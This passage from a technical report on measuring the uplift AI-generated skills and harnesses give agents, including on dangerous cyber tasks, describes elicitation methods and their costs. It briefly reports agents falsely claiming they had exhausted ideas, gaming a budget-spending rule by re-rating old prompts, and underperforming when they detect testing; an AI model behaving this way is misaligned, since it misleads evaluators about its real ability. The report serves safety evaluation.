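Bek and colleagues attribute this result to the set-up. Within the same 12 turns, the agent had to work out what might be worth writing down, write one to three skill documents, load them and solve the task. Median token use rose from about 20,000 to 40,000. Nothing tested the instructions before the agent relied on them, and there was no later task on which it could reuse them. An agent in this position mostly writes down what it already believes, so the document can't correct a mistaken belief. Bek and colleagues think self-written skills might still help if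 agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but they didn't try this.

The effect also varied somewhat by model and task type, although the average was near zero. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.330 to 0.398 with its own skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.534 to 0.488. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have concluded that self-written skills help or that they hurt, depending on the model. Scores on risk-management tasks rose by 0.034, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

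### Skills written after a success

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes, stores, tests and revises its own skills. The agent first attempts each task without a skill. If that attempt produces a usable record, the agent turns the record into a skill. Any tests it writes for the skill's code must pass before the skill enters the library. The agent then attempts the same task five more times with the skill available.

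On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 46.95% with no skill, 53.42% with its own skills and 59.67% with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code, running the same model, gained 2.7 and 1.8 points from skills they wrote from earlier runs, and about 13 points each from human-written skills.

The published figures show that the gain was in reliability and not in reach. MUSE-Autoskill produced usable skills for 47 tasks, and Lin and colleagues count the other 28 as zero. On the 47, the agent scored 74.92% without a skill. That gives

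47 × 74.92% / 75 = 46.95%,

which is exactly its score on the full set. So even without skills, it had scored nothing on the other 28. Its own skills raised the score on the 47 to 85.24%, slightly above the 81.17% it got there with human-written skills. But the same arithmetic implies that human-written skills brought its score on the other 28 tasks from zero to about 24%. The agent's own method couldn't do this, because it needs a successful run to learn from.

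Median tokens per run fell from 579,000 to 499,000 on the 47 tasks, so higher token use per run doesn't explain the improvement. Writing each skill took a further 364,000 tokens. Retesting on the same task is a bigger concern, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate the gains. They inspected all 50 generated skill packages and found no expected outputs, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. One skill, for controlling a heating system, lowered the score from 80% to 20% because it reused a calibration procedure that had worked once but wasn't robust.

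On a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, the agent solved 43 of 100 problems with no skills, 48 with skills it wrote itself and 72 with human-written ones. It attempted each problem only once, so the difference between 43 and 48 could easily be due to chance.

### Skills refined by scored practice

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an agent, the optimizer, revise a skill in response to scores. The optimizer has the same model and harness as the solver, the agent that will use the skill. It begins with a skill that contains only generic advice. It reads records of practice runs, traces failures to particular actions and writes one or two revised versions, which the system then scores. A separate reviewer agent rejects revisions that change nothing substantial or that the solver never opens. The optimizer may create up to four versions of each skill.

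The main comparison uses GPT-6 Luna in Codex on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with five runs per task:

| Condition | All 83 tasks | 7 security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| Self-written just before the task | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| SkillEvolver, a fixed two-round refinement procedure | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% | 68.6% |
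| Skill∞ | 60.7% | 51.4% |

Skills the agent wrote just before the task lowered the score by 2.6 points, while refined skills raised it by 15.2 points, more than human-written skills did. This is the best evidence that practice matters, because every condition used the same model and harness.

There are also signs that refined skills let the agent complete tasks it couldn't before. On 19 of the tasks, the agent never passed in five runs each with no skill and with the human-written one. With refined skills, it passed 30.5% of its runs on those tasks. Choosing tasks the agent had failed makes some later improvement likely by chance alone. But self-written skills produced only one pass in 95 runs on the same tasks, so chance probably explains little of the gain.

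Knowledge of the tests may also explain part of the gain. The optimizer is allowed to read the practice tasks in full, including their tests and reference solutions. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, and an early version of the skill put some parts in the wrong groups. The optimizer found the right rule in the program that generates the correct answers and wrote it into the skill, along with an export script. The agent then passed all five test runs. An agent working on a real problem would have no such program to read.

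Refinement also took an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill, mostly text the model had already processed. The agent without a skill got no comparable budget for practice.

### Comparing the designs

The absolute scores in these studies aren't comparable. Li and colleagues count a run as a pass only if it meets every check, Tao and colleagues count any positive score as a pass, and Lin and colleagues average partial scores. The uplifts are easier to compare, provided that one also looks at what each writer had to work with:

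| Study | What the writer had seen | Uplift, generated | Uplift, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The task and its files | −11.5 to −8.1 pp | +18.2 to +24.8 pp |
| Bek and colleagues | The task and its data | +0.5 pp | +16.2 pp |
| Lin and colleagues | Its own earlier run on the task | +6.5 pp | +12.7 pp |
| Tao and colleagues | Scored practice runs, tests and reference solutions | +15.2 pp | +10.9 pp |

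The uplift from generated skills rises with the amount of feedback the writer had. Practice may teach an agent things it couldn't have worked out in advance, such as which step usually fails, or it may leak information about the test into the skill. Both probably contribute, and these experiments can't separate their effects. In the *EconSkills* experiment, skills extracted from earlier runs still added about 8 points on held-out variants of the tasks, which is a partial check. A stronger check would keep the skill fixed and use new tasks with a differently written checker.

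A poor result from a skill written in one go is not evidence that the agent can't write a useful one. In the *Skill∞* comparison, a model that failed to write a useful skill in one go still managed to write one.

### Procedures, harnesses and code for AI research

Tao and colleagues also tested a component that produces other components. The optimizer's procedure is stored as a skill, which they call a meta-skill, and they let the optimizer revise it. They scored each version by how much it improved the skills it was used to write. The refined task skills reached a pass rate of 55.9% with the original procedure and 60.7% with the revised one, a difference of about 20 passes in 415 runs.

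The revision was small but sensible. The original procedure allowed the optimizer to adopt a new version of a skill that only tied with the old one, as long as the change addressed a known failure. The revised procedure required the run's records to show progress on that failure. As a result, the optimizer adopted 54% of tied versions instead of 83%. Scores rose 24 points on the five mathematics tasks but fell slightly on security, science and industrial tasks. The comparison covers only one revised procedure, so it doesn't show how reliably the method would find another improvement.

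Evidence on whole harnesses is similarly mixed. Xu's rewriting procedure helped with one model and hurt with another, and neither result shows which of the many code changes mattered.

One of the *Skill∞* tests, KernelBench, is close to the work of AI research. In it, an agent writes faster versions of programs that run neural networks on graphics chips. Tao and colleagues optimized one skill for three KernelBench problems. With the skill, the agent's programs ran on average 1.62 times as fast as the reference, compared with 1.02 times without a skill. Two of the problems reached 1.87 and 1.97, so the third reached only about 1.02. Two successes out of three are encouraging for the method, but three problems are far too few to estimate what such skills would add to AI research in general.

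### How little of this concerns dangerous tasks

Of these experiments, only Wei and colleagues' search for better agent workflows used a dangerous-capability suite, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The studies of self-written skills cover mostly office, scientific, financial and programming work. The closest tasks in those studies are a small group of security tasks in SkillsBench, and the ones Li and colleagues discuss are largely defensive, such as detecting an intrusion in network traffic or repairing a known flaw in a program.

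In the main *Skill∞* comparison, refined skills added nothing on the seven security tasks. The agent passed 18 of 35 runs both with them and without any skill. It passed 24 with human-written skills, so the tasks did leave room for a skill to help. But a single run changes the pass rate by 2.9 percentage points, and the results shifted when Tao and colleagues changed the set-up. In OpenCode, another harness, the agent passed 24 of 35 runs with refined skills and 23 with human-written ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, it passed 22 and 26. Tao and colleagues report no baseline without skills for those two set-ups, so we can't tell whether refined skills helped there. The lack of uplift in the main comparison is therefore weak evidence that refined skills don't help with security work, and even weaker evidence about attacks.

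## Searching for latent uplift within a fixed budget

When a first test finds no uplift, the component may have nothing to offer, or nobody may have got it to work yet. Latent uplift is uplift that appears only after better prompting, repairs, more attempts or practice. It matters most for dangerous tasks, because a determined attacker won't give up after one disappointing run. But an evaluator who keeps working on the component arm until its score rises may end up measuring only the effect of that work. The search therefore needs an order, a budget and a stopping rule, all fixed before it starts.

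### Rules to settle first

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes the institute's checklist for elicitation. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then test the set-up in a pilot study. They guard against leakage between the tasks they practise on and the tasks they report results on. During the experiment, they look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent has suitable tools, and work through the known prompting techniques. They write up negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches.

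AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. An evaluator of components can do the same by recording what each improvement required and which attackers could have made it.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. Under its guidance, the sets should not overlap, and nobody should look at the evaluation tasks during tuning. The guidance lists tuning on the tasks used for the reported results among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

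Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 35 tuning tasks, with one run per task. If the prompts are equally good and each run has a 50% chance of success, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the best of the ten will look, on average, about 13 points better than it is. Scoring the selected prompt with fresh runs on the evaluation tasks removes this bias.

In a suite of 50 challenges, however, a 20–30% evaluation share leaves only 10 to 15 challenges for the final comparison. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and small dangerous-capability suites probably need a larger share.

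### Seven steps, from cheap to expensive

| Step | Main cost | User it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the agent finds and opens the component | Reading the records of runs already made | Someone who installs the component and does nothing else |
| Tell the agent to use it | One sentence and a new set of runs | Someone who knows what the component is for |
| Repair plain faults | Hours of an engineer's or an agent's time | A competent programmer |
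| Improve the prompt on development tasks | Dozens or hundreds of runs | A persistent user with something to practise on |
| Raise turns and attempts | Tokens, often many times the default | Someone with money and, for repeated attempts, a target that resets |
| Let the agent refine the component | Many rounds of scored practice | Someone with practice tasks and automatic scoring |
| Train the model to use it | Computing time and access to the weights | A developer, someone who steals the weights, or anyone with an open-weight model |

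This order saves money because raising the turn limit is pointless while the agent never opens the component, and a prompt written around a crashing script has to change again once somebody fixes the script. The evaluator should save a copy of the set-up after each step. The final test can then include several of these copies and estimate uplift for users with different levels of determination, rather than only for the most determined.

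### Getting the agent to use the component

The audits of SkillsBench runs found many skills that agents never opened. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) describes two ways this happens, even when the prompt asks the agent to plan first. On an adaptive cruise control task, GLM-5 planned to load three skills but opened only the one on control loops, and the run failed. On a data-visualization task, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a plan that never mentioned the relevant skill, opened no skills, and also failed.

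These cases need different fixes. GLM-5 had already identified the right skills, so a reminder partway through might have been enough. MiniMax M2.5 first needed something to direct it to the skill, such as a clearer description. *Lost in Implicit Routing* also reports that agents select skills more reliably when selection is their only task, so a harness could select skills in a separate model call before the work begins.

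The simplest way to find latent uplift is to tell the agent to load the component. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude passed 51.2% of SkillsBench runs when it chose which of the task's human-written skills to load, and 55.4% when the prompt told it to load all of them. Adding that one-sentence instruction revealed 4.2 points of latent uplift.

Forced use doesn't always help, though. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded on 81.4% of 199 tasks with no skill, 83.4% with the right skill, and 78.4% with a wrong skill that a search engine had ranked as relevant. The drop from 81.4% to 78.4% could be chance. Usually, the wrong skill added cost without changing whether the answer was correct. A component tested on dangerous tasks is often a poor match too, because the evaluator is guessing that it suits the task. The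 evaluator should therefore keep the free-choice condition alongside the forced one and use the tuning tasks to decide which to carry forward.

An agent can also open a sound component and misapply it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent has to decide which parts of a skill to follow, how to adapt them and when to abandon them. It may follow the steps mechanically, miss a condition, or carry over an assumption that no longer holds. Before concluding that a component is useless, the evaluator should read some failed runs in which the agent opened it.

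### Repairing faults without rewriting the component

Some of those failures will be trivial and others will reflect a real limit. METR (2024), in guidelines for this kind of testing, sorts them by how easily they could be fixed:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and one fix works on nearly every task. For example, the harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left.
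- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that could do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR recommends that evaluators repair spurious failures in both the development tasks and the final test. Evaluators should try to remove real failures on the development tasks, but leave any that appear in the final test. For tradeoffs, they may patch each case, or look for a fix on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected.

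The guidelines also allow an evaluator to count a run with a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it. This may be reasonable when estimating one agent's upper limit, but it is risky when comparing two arms, because each generous judgement in the component arm adds directly to the measured uplift. The evaluator should instead fix the fault and rerun the task, applying the same rule in both arms.

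A missing software library or a wrong file path is clearly a spurious failure, but a false statement in a generated component's instructions is harder to classify. For example, a generated skill might give the wrong units for a measurement. If a specialist corrects it, the evaluator is testing a component that a human partly wrote. If the agent corrects it after seeing an error message, the component is still the AI system's own work. Both versions may be worth testing, since a real user could also consult a specialist, but the results belong in separate rows.

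### Better prompts

A 2026 case study shows how much a prompt can matter even when the agent already has the tools and the budget. An agent had to work out a judge model's hidden tastes by writing instructions for a third model, which produced poems, and using a limited number of ratings from the judge. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, telling GPT-5.5 that the judge's tastes were learnable and that high scores were possible raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412. A similar prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6, which used about the same number of ratings as before but learned more from each.

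Both arms should get a sentence like that, because it has nothing to do with any component. It also gives the agent information. In a capture-the-flag challenge, everyone knows that a flag exists and is reachable, but an intruder facing a real company doesn't know whether there is a way in. A prompt should therefore give the agent only the information that the user it represents would have.

### More turns and more attempts

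AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a low token limit can hide much of what a model can do. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon on this suite from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the tasks on which a new ability would be most worrying.

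Scores on other tasks barely rise with a higher token limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points. No single multiplier works for every benchmark, so the evaluator has to raise the limit in stages and watch the score.

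Evaluators also need to check that the agent uses the larger budget. In the case study with the poetry judge, agents with larger budgets obtained more ratings but used a smaller share of their budgets. The researchers tried several ways to get agents to continue. One harness responded to every submission with an order to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had run out of useful ideas or had reached the best solution, and those runs ended with more than half the budget unspent on average. With another harness, the researchers told the agent that it had to spend 95% of its budget before the final evaluation, and agents reached that level by rating old prompts again in very large batches.

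Replacing the agent at each submission worked better. The new agent took over the files and a summary from its predecessor. With the improved prompt, this roughly doubled the score at every budget. Judging poems is very different from attacking networks, so the size of the effect may not transfer. But a score that stops rising because agents stop trying is a poor measure of their ability, so the evaluator should record how much of the limit each arm used.

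The extra tokens can be used for longer attempts or for more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that spreading tokens over several attempts helps most on plain question-answering and least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state from step to step. Most agent tasks that test for dangerous capabilities use such an environment, so it is probably better to start with longer attempts.

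Feedback also affects how much repeated submissions help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. The test should therefore give the agent the same feedback it would get in the real activity. An intruder usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, but someone planning a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

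### What 36 dollars bought

Wei and colleagues measured how much compute several of these steps take. They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in a harness made for capture-the-flag challenges. Their main test, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high-school students. They removed ten unsolvable tasks and split the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of matching difficulty. The agent had to improve without outside knowledge or help from a stronger model, on a budget of 8 GPU-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 chip).

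| Way of improving the agent | What the budget buys | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 33 attempts of 20 turns each | 8 |
| More turns | 40 turns instead of 20, after which single attempts stop improving | 2.5 |
| A revised prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts | 8 |
| Training on its own successes | 33 successful runs, five passes of training and a final test | 7.1 |
| Redesigning its own workflow | Three rounds of search and a final test | 7.5 |

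(The three rounds follow from the published costs of 2.06 hours per round and 1.33 for the final test.)

The original agent solved 0.58 of the test tasks with a single attempt of 20 turns. Revising the prompt after each failure was the best method, and it improved that score by more than 40%, to above 0.81, for less than $36.

The 40% overstates what better prompts contributed, because the baseline agent had one attempt and the improved agent had up to 15. Prompt revision also beat plain repetition, which is a fairer comparison. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that pass@k from plain repetition understates what an attacker could do. They recommend that evaluators at least raise attempts and turns until the score levels off, and show that it has.

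The workflow search comes closest of the five to testing a generated component. The same model designed the new workflows and then worked within them, and some scored higher than the original. The search used only the success rate on the development tasks as a guide, and scores rose and fell from round to round. The published curve tracks the best workflow so far, with each workflow scored over five runs, so some of the gain may be luck. The result shows that a model can write a useful component for offensive security work without a stronger model's help, but it gives only a rough estimate of the uplift.

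The prices come from running a modestly sized open model on easy challenges. Running a frontier model on a hard range at 50 million tokens per attempt would cost far more, but the user might need fewer attempts.

### Targets that reset and targets that don't

How an attacker can spend those hours depends on whether they can reset the target after a failure. They can reset a program on their own computer, but often can't reset a live network.

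When the target resets, the attacker can learn from failures on the target itself. Revising the prompt between attempts at the same test task then fairly imitates what the attacker would do, although it would normally count as tuning on the test set. The result applies to that target and doesn't show that the agent has become better at attacking other targets.

When the target doesn't reset, all improvement has to happen before the attempt, on other tasks or on a copy of the target. The evaluator should freeze the component, the prompt and the weights, then allow one attempt per task. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget produced much larger gains in resettable environments because, without resets, training and workflow search use up most of the budget before the attack begins.

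A component can help in one kind of environment and hurt in the other. For example, a generated routine that makes the agent try many options quickly may raise the success rate on a resettable challenge, but could end the attempt early on a network that blocks noisy visitors. The evaluator should therefore report results for the two kinds of environment separately.

### Practice and training

The evaluator can let the agent refine the component, as Skill∞ did, but this can take millions of tokens per skill and must use only the tuning tasks. Afterwards the evaluator should repeat the earlier checks, because a rewritten description may change how often the agent opens the component.

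Training the model comes last because it changes the most. Wei and colleagues trained their model on its 33 successful runs from the development tasks. After five passes through these runs, it did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, its solutions were less varied, and it was less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Training can make an agent more reliable while reducing the range of tasks it can solve when given many attempts.

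To train a model to use a component, an evaluator would use successful runs in which the agent opened the component. But if only the model in the component arm were trained, the difference between that arm and the baseline arm would include the effect of training. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would also train the baseline agent on its own successful runs, with the same computing time.

A 2024 METR study compared the effect of a developer's training with the effect of work on the harness. It used 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and question-answering. In the same simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on about 30%. METR then added tools, improved the prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score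 to 38%, but the gain over the simple harness wasn't statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate the gain from training. The study may also have understated what further work could add, because the tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities, where developers may have left more room for improvement, and METR couldn't train the model with full access to its weights. The models tested were from a much weaker generation, but the results are still a reason not to assume that harness work will always uncover a lot. Two popular open-source harnesses even did worse than METR's simplest one, so adding components to a harness can also hide ability.

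### Effort on one arm or both

All seven steps raise the same problem. If the evaluator spends a week improving the component arm and leaves the baseline at its default settings, the difference between them includes the week's work. Write B₀ and C₀ for the default scores of the baseline and component arms, and B* and C* for their scores after the search. Then

C* − B₀ = (C* − B*) + (B* − B₀).

The left side is the one-sided estimate. The first term on the right is the equal-effort uplift, and the second is what the same effort would have achieved without the component. Suppose the scores are

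| | Default | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline arm | 20% | 35% |
| Component arm | 22% | 45% |

The default run shows an uplift of 2 points, the one-sided estimate is 25, and the uplift with equal effort on both arms is 10. The other 15 points in the one-sided estimate came from better prompts, longer runs and repairs that would have helped even without the component. Part of the gain that Skill∞ reported is also of this kind, because only one arm benefited from practice.

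Equal effort means giving each arm the same search budget, counted in tokens, runs and working hours, but not necessarily the same prompt. A prompt that suits an agent with a large tool library may be poor for one without it, so each arm should use the best prompt found within its budget. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction between scoring, which should always be comparable, and the way a model produces its answers, which may need to vary if the aim is to find its best performance.

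It is hard to decide whether the baseline agent may write its own component during practice. If this is allowed, the comparison measures what this particular component adds for someone who could have the same agent build another; otherwise, it measures what any such component adds. An evaluator deciding whether to publish the component needs the first measurement, because a component that anyone's agent can reproduce in an afternoon gives an attacker little extra help.

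Tuning both arms with equal effort can still miss uplift, because the evaluator's budget may be much smaller than a determined user's. Suppose 100 tuning runs bring both arms from 20% to 30%, because simple prompt fixes help both equally and the component still has an undiscovered fault. By 400 runs, someone has found and fixed the fault, and the component arm reaches 50% while the baseline reaches 33%. An evaluator who stopped at 100 runs would report no uplift, but a user who kept going would get 17 points of uplift. The gap can also shrink if the baseline agent catches up once it has enough turns. Measuring at two or three levels of effort at least shows whether the gap is growing or closing.

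The equal-effort uplift better measures what the component adds, and any report should base its claim about the component on that estimate. The one-sided estimate shows how far somebody with the component could get beyond the agent as it ships. The evaluator should also report C*, since uplift alone doesn't show how dangerous the agent is.

The one-sided estimate can also save money if the evaluator searches the component arm first. The evaluator can keep the default baseline if no change improves it, so apart from chance B* is at least as high as B₀. The one-sided estimate is therefore an upper limit on the equal-effort uplift at that budget. If a thorough search raises the component arm only 1 point above the default baseline, there is little reason to pay for a matching search of the baseline arm. If the lead is 25 points, the baseline arm must get the same budget before anyone attributes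 the gain to the component. Any fix that doesn't depend on the component, such as a corrected time limit, should go into both arms immediately.

### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, evaluators can stop early to get a low score or continue indefinitely to get a high one. METR's guidelines require evaluators to fix or patch all spurious failures. After that, work on the development tasks ends when they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important if new ones keep emerging.

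For token budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* offers a numerical test:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

This gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the curve counts as flat if the result is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks with five attempts each, so one more success adds 1/355, or 0.28 points. The curve for that suite is flat only if the second half of the budget brings at most one new success. None of the ten models had a flat curve at 50 million tokens per attempt.

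METR (2026) observes that the ordinary score is a fair summary when the curve is flat. When more spending still raises the score substantially, evaluators need to report the spending with the score. AISI treats the score on a rising curve as a lower bound on ability, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

Combining these rules, an evaluator can stop searching when

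- no known plain fault remains in either arm
- the main causes of failure on the tuning tasks have had a serious attempt at a fix
- doubling the turns or attempts adds less than a threshold chosen in advance
- the last few changes to the prompt or component brought no gain that survived a rerun

or when the money runs out. In the last case, the report should state which conditions the search didn't meet. It should also avoid calling the measured uplift a lower bound. The component arm's score may well be one, but the baseline might have risen faster with more spending, and then the true uplift would be smaller.

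A flat curve applies only to the set-up that was tested. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, extra turns stopped helping after 40, and the records show agents repeating the same command. A small routine that broke the loop might have made further turns useful. A curve can flatten because the agent is nowhere near solving the task, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, or because it has almost finished, as with Claude Mythos Preview on the same task. A system may also perform below its ability when something in the task indicates that it is being tested.

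The evaluator can test the search on a case where the hidden capability is already known. METR suggests using a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. For components, an equivalent would be a human-written skill with a known uplift of, say, 18 points, after someone outside the team has made its description vague and broken one of its file paths. If the search recovers only 3 of the 18 points, then finding no latent uplift in a generated component is very weak evidence that there is none.

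At the end, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and recommends that another team then try to improve it. In a component test, that team should work on both arms with the same budget for each, because improving only the component arm would make the comparison one-sided again.

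## How uplift depends on the model, the harness and other components

Every uplift figure comes from one model in one harness, alongside the agent's other components. With a different model or harness, the same component may add much more, add nothing or do harm. In SkillsBench, for example, the gain from the same skills ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across configurations. Most of the evidence on this is about whole harnesses written by people, but it is relevant to generated components because they become part of a harness.

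### The same harness with different models

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publicly records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. Models typically ran each benchmark in both a general-purpose harness and one built for that benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialized harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which has general-assistant questions that require browsing the web and reading files, it helped some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. In the strongest cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues equate that with roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

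The choice of harness also affected which model looked best. On GAIA, two models kept their order only 58% of the time when the harness changed, barely more often than chance. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly held.

To compare the importance of models and harnesses, Gundlach and colleagues used a regression, which predicts one quantity from several others. They predicted

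logit(accuracy) = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

a scale on which a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Cost and benchmark alone gave an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that they accounted for about 52% of the variation, with a penalty for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added a separate term for each model and, in another version, a separate term for each harness. The harness terms raised the figure more.

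That result has several limits. Most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to distinguish a good harness from an easy benchmark. Most comparisons used the same general-purpose harness as the baseline, and some of the specialized ones may be tuned to their benchmark. The regression also holds cost constant, so it measures value for money rather than the best performance a well-funded attacker could get. Finally, it estimates a single effect of each harness for all models, although the GAIA results show that the effect varies.

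A more balanced experiment found that the model mattered more. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the pairing of model and harness for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest. But whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models and harnesses are included. For three of the five models, on tasks about long patient records, changing the harness affected scores more than changing the model did.

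### Three harnesses on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three harnesses with five models on 139 GAIA questions, allowing three attempts at each. The first harness was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also used. The second gives the model three roles: planning, doing the work, and judging whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a single plan and then carries it out. These are the success rates on the 86 harder questions, counting completed runs only:

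| Model | ReAct | Plan, act and rate | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 53% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace's main result is a 28-point gap between the best and worst harness for Opus 4.7, after excluding runs affected by a software fault. Some of that gap may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Replacing the rating step with a single fixed plan lowered Haiku's score by about 28 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Haiku failed to complete some runs in both harnesses, but its score still falls by 20 points if those runs count as failures.

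The records of failed runs help explain such differences. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 command-line tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a leaner harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. PI sets no time limit on commands, so when a command hangs, the agent waits indefinitely and never sees an error. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands. A generated component that limits every command to ten minutes could therefore add almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra but help a model that doesn't set its own limits a lot. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and this stopped 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept issuing the same malformed edit.

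Large effects like these may be exceptions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were reliably within 5 points. But with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, a gap that averaging over models would have hidden. The model's responses often hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't let it continue.

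### Two components at once

Components also affect one another. A factorial design measures this by testing every combination. With two components, A and B, it needs four arms:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 30% | 33% |
| With A | 32% | 50% |

Let a be 1 when A is installed and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for B. The success rate in each arm is

J = μ + αa + βb + γab.

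Here μ is the baseline of 30%, α is what A adds alone (2 points), and β is what B adds alone (3 points). The interaction γ is what remains:

γ = 50 − 32 − 33 + 30 = 15 points.

Together the components add 20 points, of which 15 belong to the combination. Neither would have looked important by itself.

If the evaluator adds components one at a time, the credit each one gets depends on the order. If A is added first, A gets 2 points and B gets 18; if B is added first, B gets 3 and A gets 17. *Beyond the Model* (2026) uses this sequential method, adding tools, context compression, planning and other parts to a minimal coding harness. The method shows what each part adds to those already present, but not what it would add in a different configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the cruder mistake of making a single comparison between "agent" and "baseline" and crediting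 the whole effect to whichever feature is in the agent's name.

Factorial studies often report a main effect, which is a component's uplift averaged over the conditions of the other components. This average can also mislead. For A, it is (2 + 17) / 2 = 9.5 points, although A adds 2 points in one condition and 17 in the other. A safety report should therefore give the results of all four arms.

Two components can have a large interaction even when neither makes the other work better. Suppose an attack has two steps and the agent succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the attack 1% of the time. One component raises the success rate on the first step to 90%, and another does the same for the second. Either component alone raises the overall rate to 9%, but both together raise it to 81%, so the interaction is 81 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 64 percentage points. On a ratio scale there is no interaction,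 because each component multiplies the overall rate by nine whether or not the other is present. Percentage points are the better scale here because they show how often the attack would succeed.

Components can also replace each other. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had an agent translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: a search tool for looking up definitions, feedback from the Lean compiler, and a specialist model that wrote first drafts. Averaged over the conditions with and without the specialist model, the share of faithful translations was

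| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
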